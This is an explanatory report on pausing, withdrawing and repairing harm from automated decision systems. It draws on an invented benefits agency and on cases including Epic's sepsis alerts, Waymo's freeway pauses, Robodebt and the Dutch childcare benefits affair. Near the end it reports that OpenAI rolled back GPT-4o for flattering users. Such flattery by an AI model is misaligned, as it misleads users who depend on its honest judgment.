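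A rule that no group may be made worse off favours manual selection, because the model more than doubles the number of wrongful flags on disabled applicants. The rule is attractive because it stops the agency from justifying one group's losses by another group's gains. But it favours manual selection only if manual selection is also the baseline. Compared with the present situation, switching to manual selection would mean 17.2 more wrongful flags a week for everyone else. The rule is also very sensitive to chance. If the agency tracked 20 groups and the model treated each of them exactly as caseworkers do, about half would still appear worse off in any given period. The agency therefore needs to set a margin that a difference must exceed before it counts.

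A method that wrongly flags fewer people overall can still break anti-discrimination law, which varies between countries. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, a practice that applies to everyone but puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Suppose disabled people submit 80 of the 1,000 applications a week and commit fraud as often as anyone else. The model then wrongly flags about 18% of honest disabled applicants and 6% of other honest applicants, while manual selection wrongly flags about 8% of each group. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but the agency would struggle to show that its method is proportionate, because the third option in the table would protect disabled applicants and miss less than one additional fraud a week.

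That third option does well under all three rules. It has the lowest total, leaves no group worse off than under manual selection, and removes the disparity that the agency would have had to justify. Decision rules do sometimes conflict, but an operator should check whether the conflict arises only because it has been given just two options.

The agency can use the mixed option only if it knows who is disabled before it scores an application, and many applicants won't have told it. British law generally allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others, but the same approach would be legally riskier if it favoured an ethnic group.

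The director should also ask how uncertain the figure of 6.4 is. It comes from the weekly exercise that keeps the manual baseline current, in which caseworkers pick only about ten applications, on average fewer than one of them from a disabled applicant. Ten weeks of the exercise would produce about eight flags of disabled applicants, which is consistent with anything from 3 to 16 flags a week under full manual selection. A year of results narrows this range to between 6 and 11. The agency can therefore be fairly confident after a year, but not after ten weeks, that the model flags disabled applicants more often than caseworkers would.

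### Which corrections to try first

The agency should start with the fastest way to limit the harm that doesn't require knowing the cause. Starting the same day, it can keep paying disabled applicants while it investigates them. They would still be investigated, but nobody would lose a home because of it.

Next, an experienced caseworker could read all 16 applications from disabled people that are flagged each week before any investigation begins. At half an hour each, this takes one working day. To reduce wrongful flags to the level of manual selection, the caseworker has to correctly clear about seven of the 16 each week. The agency would know within four weeks whether this was happening, without waiting for investigations to close. Someone else should recheck a sample of the cleared applications for missed fraud.

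Reading the files may also reveal the cause. If the cause is a confusing field on the form, the agency can correct that field and test the change on past applications. Retraining comes last because it is slow, can introduce new faults, and may not address the cause, as Kolla and colleagues found with the veterans' risk model.

If the caseworker clears too few flags and nobody has found the cause after four weeks, the agency moves to manual selection for disabled applicants. It should write down this deadline at the review, because otherwise each new correction could keep the model in use for another few months.

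### Michigan's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, to alert staff to patients who may have it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' account in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, comparing alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

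| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | Down 35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | Up 43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues note that this could explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but that the total number of alerts also rose, creating more work for already overstretched staff.

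Judging by the weekly figures, the nurses were probably almost as quick as a statistical check would have been. Before the first COVID-19 cases, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients had an alert each week. A three-sigma control chart based on that variation would have an upper limit of about 10.3%. The share of patients with an alert passed that limit in the second week, at 10.6%, and reached 15.2% in the third. A chart might therefore have warned Michigan a week or two earlier, though probably less, because one health system's figures vary more than the combined figures of 24 hospitals. A chart of the total number of alerts would have given no warning in the second week, because the total fell slightly as the hospitals emptied.

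Michigan paused the alerts without establishing that they were wrong, and Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy either. The pause looks risky under the threshold formula, because sepsis can kill and the harm from a missed case may be irreversible. It is easier to defend given the fallback, since doctors and nurses were still looking for sepsis themselves. Wong and colleagues also point out that early warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve patients' outcomes.

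Later evidence also suggests that hospitals lose less by switching off this model than its headline accuracy implies. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but only 63% when the data came from before clinicians suspected sepsis. It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts in 2023. An alert adds little if the doctor already suspects sepsis or nobody reads it. Pausing TREWS, a rival system from Johns Hopkins, would be harder to justify because it reduced deaths from sepsis in a prospective trial.

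A hospital could also have switched off only some of the alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital stays and still found many false alarms. It recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and silence some of the alerts. But during the emergency of April 2020, a hospital would have had to work out which ones to silence, so pausing them all was quicker and may have been safer.

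### Waymo's freeway pauses

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and each time this led to a restriction on their freeway driving. The table draws on *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, and on Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Six cases of cars driving past closure signs in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April | Seven cars in closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May | Three cars in a closure on 5 November, and one that tried to pass a police traffic break on 6 November |
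| Who acted | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), then Waymo |
| How quickly | The committee began meeting on 20 April | The committee met the next day | The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November |
| What changed | Limits on freeway driving | Limits on freeway driving until 25 June | A ban on driverless freeway trips in California, then a pause nationwide |

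After the May events, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and began returning to the freeways on 25 June. The update did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to the company, none involved a collision or an injury.

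The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incidents kept recurring. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, Sataua (2026) reported on 18 November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. At about the same time, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled. It had already corrected that fault with software, so it did not need to restrict where those cars drove.

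Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers is good evidence for keeping its city service, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the company was right to pause its freeway service. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same 271.3 million miles. The comparison covers only surface streets because the company had driven too few freeway miles to include them.

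The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. If each of the 11 incidents in the autumn had carried an independent 20% chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none would still have been 9%. A collision with road workers at freeway speed would be severe and irreversible, which is a reason to act early.

Stopping the whole service over a fault on freeways would probably have hurt more people than it protected, because Waymo's cars appear to have fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers do. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, average human drivers would have about 31 more injury crashes over 10 million miles of city driving. Independent research supports the direction of this result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, found 68% fewer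 crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police (summarized in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Some people can still be worse off even when the overall record is good. Lewinsky notes in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was an exception in the institute's 2021 to 2024 study. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the problem may have been temporary or due to a small sample. Freeway construction crews are a clearer example, because they face a new risk from Waymo cars entering their work zones while passengers get most of the benefit. Under a rule that no group may be made worse off, Waymo would have to show that its cars endanger those crews no more than human drivers do. It has not published a freeway crash rate that could show this.

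### Why decisions come late

Zheng and colleagues use the term "decision inertia" for organisations' tendency to keep a decision long after the conditions behind it have changed. Some delay is reasonable, since a new decision may need validation, a regulator's approval and changes to other people's work. Other causes of delay are harder to defend, although there is little direct evidence of how much each contributes to late decisions about AI.

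Money already spent can put pressure on an agency to keep a model. Suppose an agency has paid €2 million for one. That money is gone whether or not the agency keeps the model, so only future costs and harms should affect the decision. But the director who approved the purchase may find it embarrassing to abandon the model. This pressure doesn't always prevent withdrawal. Amsterdam, for example, stopped its welfare model.

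A deployer that depends on a vendor may have only crude options, such as switching the system off. Michigan could silence the sepsis alerts, but it couldn't rewrite a commercial model to suit COVID-19 patients. Waymo develops its own software and owns its cars, and in June it updated all the affected cars in 13 days. The invented agency would have to ask its provider for a fix and wait, perhaps behind larger customers. If its contract required full payment during a suspension, it would also have a financial reason not to suspend the system.

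Authority is often unclear because the people who see a problem can't stop the system. At the invented agency, the quality manager sees the count, the head of payments hears from families, the provider understands the model, and the director can switch the system off. Each might reasonably assume someone else is dealing with the problem.

People can also argue for months about what caused a harm. The provider might blame the agency's new form for the extra flags on disabled applicants, while the agency blames the latest update. They need to settle this to fix the fault, but they can limit the harm sooner, because the mixed option would protect disabled applicants whoever is right. Michigan's pause followed the same logic.

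Finally, people can make a problem look smaller by describing it differently. Waymo called its November events "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not ended. An agency might call a stopped payment an "administrative delay", and it would then no longer count towards any threshold for stopping the system. A US agency that reclassifies a use as not high-impact just after a bad result should be suspected of the same thing.

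### Making it easier to stop

Waymo's May pause is the best evidence for naming in advance who can stop a system. The Field Safety Committee met the day after the incidents and then restricted freeway driving. A separate Safety Board first reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. If the pause had also needed the board's approval, the cars might have stayed on the freeways for another two or three weeks. An operator can copy this by letting one person or a small group quickly impose a temporary stop, while a more senior group takes longer over the permanent decision.

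This is one company's account of its own conduct, and the autumn events show that having the authority to stop a system doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Freeway trips evidently continued after 6 November, since three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, and the nationwide pause came only after the DMV had acted.

The invented agency built default suspension into its stop level, so the system stops if the director keeps postponing the decision. This will occasionally cause an unnecessary suspension. If the true rate were 70, chance alone would produce a week of 80 or more about once a year. A two-week suspension would then send about 20 more honest people for investigation, which is a modest harm to accept for protection against such delay.

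There is little evidence on how well such defaults work. The White House told US agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacked the required safeguards, but some agencies seem to have kept using it without a waiver. A default is probably more reliable if software enforces it, for example if the system automatically stops scoring applications once the director's permission has expired.

Outside reviewers have less to lose when a system is stopped. California's DMV acted six days after the first of the two incidents it cited, and could impose its decision on a company that wanted to keep operating. A reviewer without that power may achieve much less. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July the head of NHTSA warned driverless car companies about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers, but the warning did not prevent the events of November. Outside reviewers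 also depend on good data, and the IIHS study concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

People agree to a suspension more easily when everyone knows what would end it. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways, though it has given no timetable. A hospital or an agency can gather similar proof through what Yousef and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the system processes live cases but staff don't see its output. The researchers caution that silent deployment can't show how the output would affect people's decisions.

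If the invented agency had to suspend its model over the flags on disabled applicants, it could run a corrected version silently for four weeks. In that time, the old version would have flagged about 64 disabled applicants, and caseworkers would flag about 32. A count near 32 would suggest the correction had worked. The agency would still need to examine those applications before switching the model back on, because a model can flag the right number of people but the wrong ones.

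## Taking a system out of service and repairing past harm

Suppose the invented benefits agency permanently withdraws its fraud model after two years. At the launch rate, the model has flagged 10,400 applications by then, 6,240 of them wrongfully. Investigators recorded the other 4,160 as fraud, but an auditor discovers that some of those findings were also wrong, because the application form had counted disability grants as undeclared income.

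When an agency switches off a fraud-detection model, the model stops flagging people, but those already wrongly found to have committed fraud will still owe the agency money, and other organisations may still have them on record as fraudsters. The agency has to find these people and undo each decision, which can take far longer than switching off the software.

### The steps of a withdrawal

1. Switch to the fallback. The agency has tested manual selection for a day each quarter, so its caseworkers can take over. It also has to replace the scores wherever else staff use them, such as in ordering the queue. At Mayo Clinic, the fallback for the prostate algorithm was another model.
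2. Tell people. Caseworkers need to know the same day so that they stop relying on old scores. Applicants under investigation need to know whether it will continue and when their payments will restart.
3. Preserve records. The agency keeps the model, its scores, the original applications and the letters it sent, and suspends any automatic deletion.
4. Find everyone affected by past errors, including people who never complained.
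5. Reopen their decisions. The agency pauses debt collection first, then rechecks the cases itself instead of waiting for appeals.
6. Compensate people for what the error cost them, as well as refunding what they paid.
7. Correct the outputs elsewhere. Fraud findings may have reached a debt collector, a housing office or the provider's training data.

Steps 3 and 7 call for both keeping and removing the old scores. The agency can do both by putting the originals in a sealed archive that only the redress team can open, and deleting or correcting every copy that staff use for decisions. EU privacy law generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to. To check whether those recipients acted, the agency could pick 20 wrongly accused people and, with their permission, ask each recipient three months later what its files contain about them.

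To find the people affected, the agency needs to search its records and then check what the search missed. Suppose it searches its 4,160 fraud findings for those involving disability grants and gets 600 files, of which 400 prove wrong. It then rechecks a random 200 of the other 3,560 and finds six more errors. That suggests about 107 errors among those 3,560, with a range of roughly 40 to 230, so the agency should look for another cause of error before it ends the review.

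### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian scheme Robodebt used automated rules, without machine learning, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

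Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate A$13,000 in unreported income for the time she was on benefits. Because the arithmetic worked as designed, no measure of software faults would have revealed the problem.

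In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging had no proper legal basis. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in LSJ's *Historic $475m robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*.

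Redress for Robodebt has now taken longer than the scheme lasted. The dates below come mainly from Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* and *New robodebt class action settlement*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | The government paid most of the refunds |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approved a first class action settlement |
| September 2022 | Victims received about A$112 million, calculated much like interest on the money they had repaid |
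| September 2024 | The victims' lawyers appealed against that settlement |
| November 2025 | Services Australia invited eligible people to register for a new one |
| 23 June 2026 | The court approved the new settlement, worth another A$475 million in compensation |

SBS notes that the first settlement was reached before the Royal Commission and so did not account for what the commission later uncovered. An early settlement gets money to people sooner, but if the organisation's records are still closed, nobody knows what a fair sum would be.

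The new compensation adds to more than A$1.8 billion from 2020, including refunds and cancelled debts, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for the new money. A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) set out a proposal to make A$403.55 million of the A$475 million available for claims. If the court accepted that division and everyone who registered is eligible, the average payment would be about A$3,200.

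The scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them were not eligible for the new settlement, so subtracting 125,000 from that number doesn't give the number who missed out. But any compensation process that requires victims to register will miss some who have moved, distrust the agency or never open the letter. An agency that already knows whom it harmed can pay them without making them register.

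People can also lose benefits if the rules count compensation as income. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says the payments will not affect benefits and will be exempt from tax and debt recovery, although the income tax exemption still needed legislation. The department expected the first payments to be made before the end of 2026.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

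The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. A self-learning model contributed to these errors. According to Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, the authority used the model from 2013 to 2019 to select applications for checks, and the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

The model selected only some of the victims and didn't determine what happened to them. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency. Under a strict interpretation of the law, a parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs could have to repay the entire year's benefit. The highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. A perfectly fair model would therefore have spread the harm more evenly without making it less severe.

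In this case too, managers did not act on a warning. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, advised them in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the authority that August. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress.

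About 69,600 parents applied for redress. Officials checked each case quickly, then assessed most of them in detail. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims, far more than the 26,000 families in early accounts. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament, shows that the quick check had missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment recognised. That is about a third of all recognised victims, so an agency that stopped after a quick search of its files could miss many people.

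Recognised parents receive at least €30,000. The calculation includes 25% of the amount they lost, for material damage, and €500 for every six months their problems lasted, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The average award is about €40,400, and roughly 60% of parents received the minimum.

Parents whose losses were greater can claim for further damage, and redress has slowed most for these claims. In July 2026, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) reported more than 20,000 such claims and forecast about 26,000. The original committee, which assessed each person's actual losses, would have needed at least another ten to twenty years. The government is therefore moving parents to a route with standard amounts or to one run by a foundation, SGH, and aims to compensate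 everyone by the end of 2027.

That date looks doubtful. SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would finish about 4,500 more by the end of 2027, but the ministry counted about 7,250 cases in its queue in July. The newer standard route had produced only about 75 signed settlements in its first six months.

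Legal deadlines haven't solved the problem. By the end of 2025, judges had set the redress organisation 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026, the highest administrative court concluded that fines for lateness no longer worked as an incentive. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including debt relief and support for families, and the government had set aside €11.6 billion.

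Payments can't undo some harms. Authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into care, according to Amnesty International figures cited by Frimpong. The government had promised to review the files on these removals, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review was on hold in September 2026. A court in The Hague has since held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked parliamentary questions about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

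### Missing records and mistaken payments

Poor records have damaged the Dutch redress operation. In 2022, while a parliamentary inquiry was still collecting evidence, a tax official knew of a store of tens of millions of documents about the affair. The inquiry finished in 2024 without it. Palmen learned of the store in July 2025 and parliament only in April 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026). The government regrets the delay and denies any intent to hide information. When parliament debated the matter in September, investigators were still looking into whether officials had deliberately withheld documents, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026).

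The second is a dispute about who counts as a victim. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings about it. The mistakes also delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's summary, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

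Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. Part of the argument is about parents whose benefits stopped after they supposedly failed to answer a letter, in cases where the redress organisation couldn't show that the tax authority had sent one. Palmen points out that the postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. She refuses to reassess everyone because it would cause great distress and further delay.

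Both positions could be partly right. If NRC is correct, some of the 14,805 parents whom the quick check "missed" may not have been victims, and the check was more accurate than it looks. The government could estimate the error by reassessing a few hundred randomly chosen parents who agreed to take part, and promising that nobody would have to repay anything. Volunteers might differ from other parents, but even a rough estimate would be more useful than the current argument.

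The invented agency can avoid much of this by compensating people in a simple way. If assessing each of the 6,240 wrongfully flagged people took ten hours, the work would take about 39 staff-years. The agency could instead pay everyone a fixed €200 automatically, at a cost of about €1.25 million, and assess only those who report a larger loss. If 500 people did, the assessments would take about three staff-years. Some people would receive more than they lost, but that is usually better than making a family wait ten years. The fixed sum should still be related to the typical loss, because a much larger sum would make every mistake expensive and attract more claims to check.

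### AI debris

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for the institutional, social and technical effects of an AI system that continue to influence decisions after its active use ends. He divides them into six kinds and gives a question to help an auditor recognise each one. The questions below are paraphrased, and the examples apply them to the invented agency.

| Kind of debris | Question | Example at the invented agency |
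|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? | Eligible people avoid applying |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for repair? | The agency and the provider each refer victims to the other |
| Capability | Can staff still do the task without the system? | New caseworkers have never selected applications by hand |
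| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | A fraud marker remains on a file |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Seasonal workers still go to the "high-risk" desk |
| Equity | Are particular people still bearing unresolved harm? | A family is still repaying a debt it never owed |

Procedural debris, such as habits staff learned from the system, is probably the easiest kind to overlook. Caseworkers who saw the model flag seasonal workers for two years may keep selecting them, so its pattern of errors could continue under manual selection. The agency could check for this by comparing the people caseworkers select now with those they selected before the model launched.

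Frimpong proposes that regulators consider requiring a withdrawal report for AI that affects people's rights, safety or access to resources. The report would follow a checklist that begins with the reason for the withdrawal and a freeze on the system's records. It then covers incidents, contaminated data, old workflows, lost skills, redress and the name of a responsible officer, and ends with lessons for future purchases. For each step, the checklist lists the evidence an auditor should see, such as a decision log or a register of corrections.

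Frimpong's proposal has no validated measures. He leaves an index for scoring debris to future work, and nobody has shown that organisations that complete the checklist repair more harm. The evidence for debris is also uneven. One of his two cases is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to penalise women's CVs, and he acknowledges that no public evidence shows it had a lasting effect on Amazon's hiring. The Dutch case is much better documented, but most of its harm came from officials and the law, so calling all of it AI debris would overstate the model's role.

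He also says the main practical obstacle is that an organisation would have to write down the evidence most likely to be used against it. He therefore expects the report to work only if a regulator or a contract requires it and the law gives some protection to those who disclose failures honestly, as in aviation. This protection should cover the staff who report a failure. If it also shielded the organisation from claims, victims would lose compensation because the organisation had disclosed the failure.

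### When withdrawal itself causes harm

Withdrawing the hypothetical agency's model would increase wrongful flags from 60 to 80 a week if manual selection still performed as it did at launch. The agency could offset this by investigating fewer people, but it would have to plan for that before the switch. Withdrawing a chatbot raises a different problem, because people can depend on it for work or company.

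OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. It had rolled GPT-4o back that April for flattering users. Many users objected to the removal, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the sudden removal of models that people relied on in their work a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

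On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Developers who built products on a closely related version had received about three months' notice. OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some users needed more time to move tasks such as creative work, and preferred its conversational style and warmth. By January, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

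For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people, and those still using a model at the end are probably the most dependent on it. OpenAI's figure measures only how many people used the model. To measure how much they lost, OpenAI would have needed to follow a sample of regular users before and after the change.

Dependence is a reason to withdraw a system carefully, but it is a poor reason to keep a harmful one. The warmth that users missed may have been closely related to the flattery that had made GPT-4o risky for some of them. For a chatbot without an urgent fault, the invented agency could phase out the old version over three months:

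- In the first month, it closes the old version to new users, tells existing users the end date and lets them download their conversations.
- In the second, it makes the new version the default but lets people switch back, and asks those who do what they still need.
- In the third, staff contact people who rely on the old version, such as a blind applicant who uses it to complete forms, and arrange an alternative before it closes.

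If the chatbot were giving dangerous advice, three months would be far too long. The agency would stop it at once and put the same effort into support afterwards, starting with a phone number that a person answers.

### When a system may return

An operator may later see reason to reuse a system it suspended, or even one it meant to withdraw permanently. The hypothetical agency should set four conditions for returning its fraud model to service before anyone asks to use it again.

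The first condition for restarting the system is that staff have found the cause of the harm. A fall in complaints while the model is off doesn't show that they have, because the model can't flag anyone during that time. The cause may also lie outside the software. Robodebt's method was unlawful, so no update could have made it acceptable.

Second, the agency has tested the correction. Staff can run the corrected model on the preserved records of past applications to see whether it still flags the people whom the old one wrongly accused. They should also test it on cases that the provider has never seen.

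Third, the director has signed a new reassessment. It should cover outstanding redress as well as the forecasts for the corrected model. If hundreds of people are still waiting for the agency to reopen their decisions, and the restart needs the same staff, their cases should come first.

The last condition is a limited restart, in which the agency could use the model for a random tenth of applications, keep manual selection for the rest, and continue to pay everyone under investigation. If 60% of the model's flags and 80% of the caseworkers' flags were wrongful, about 33 flags from the model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Collecting those flags would take three to four weeks, and closing the investigations would take another six.

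So few flags would reveal almost nothing about rare harms or small groups. The agency should therefore expand in stages, perhaps to a third of applications and then to all of them, and keep the original stop levels in force throughout.
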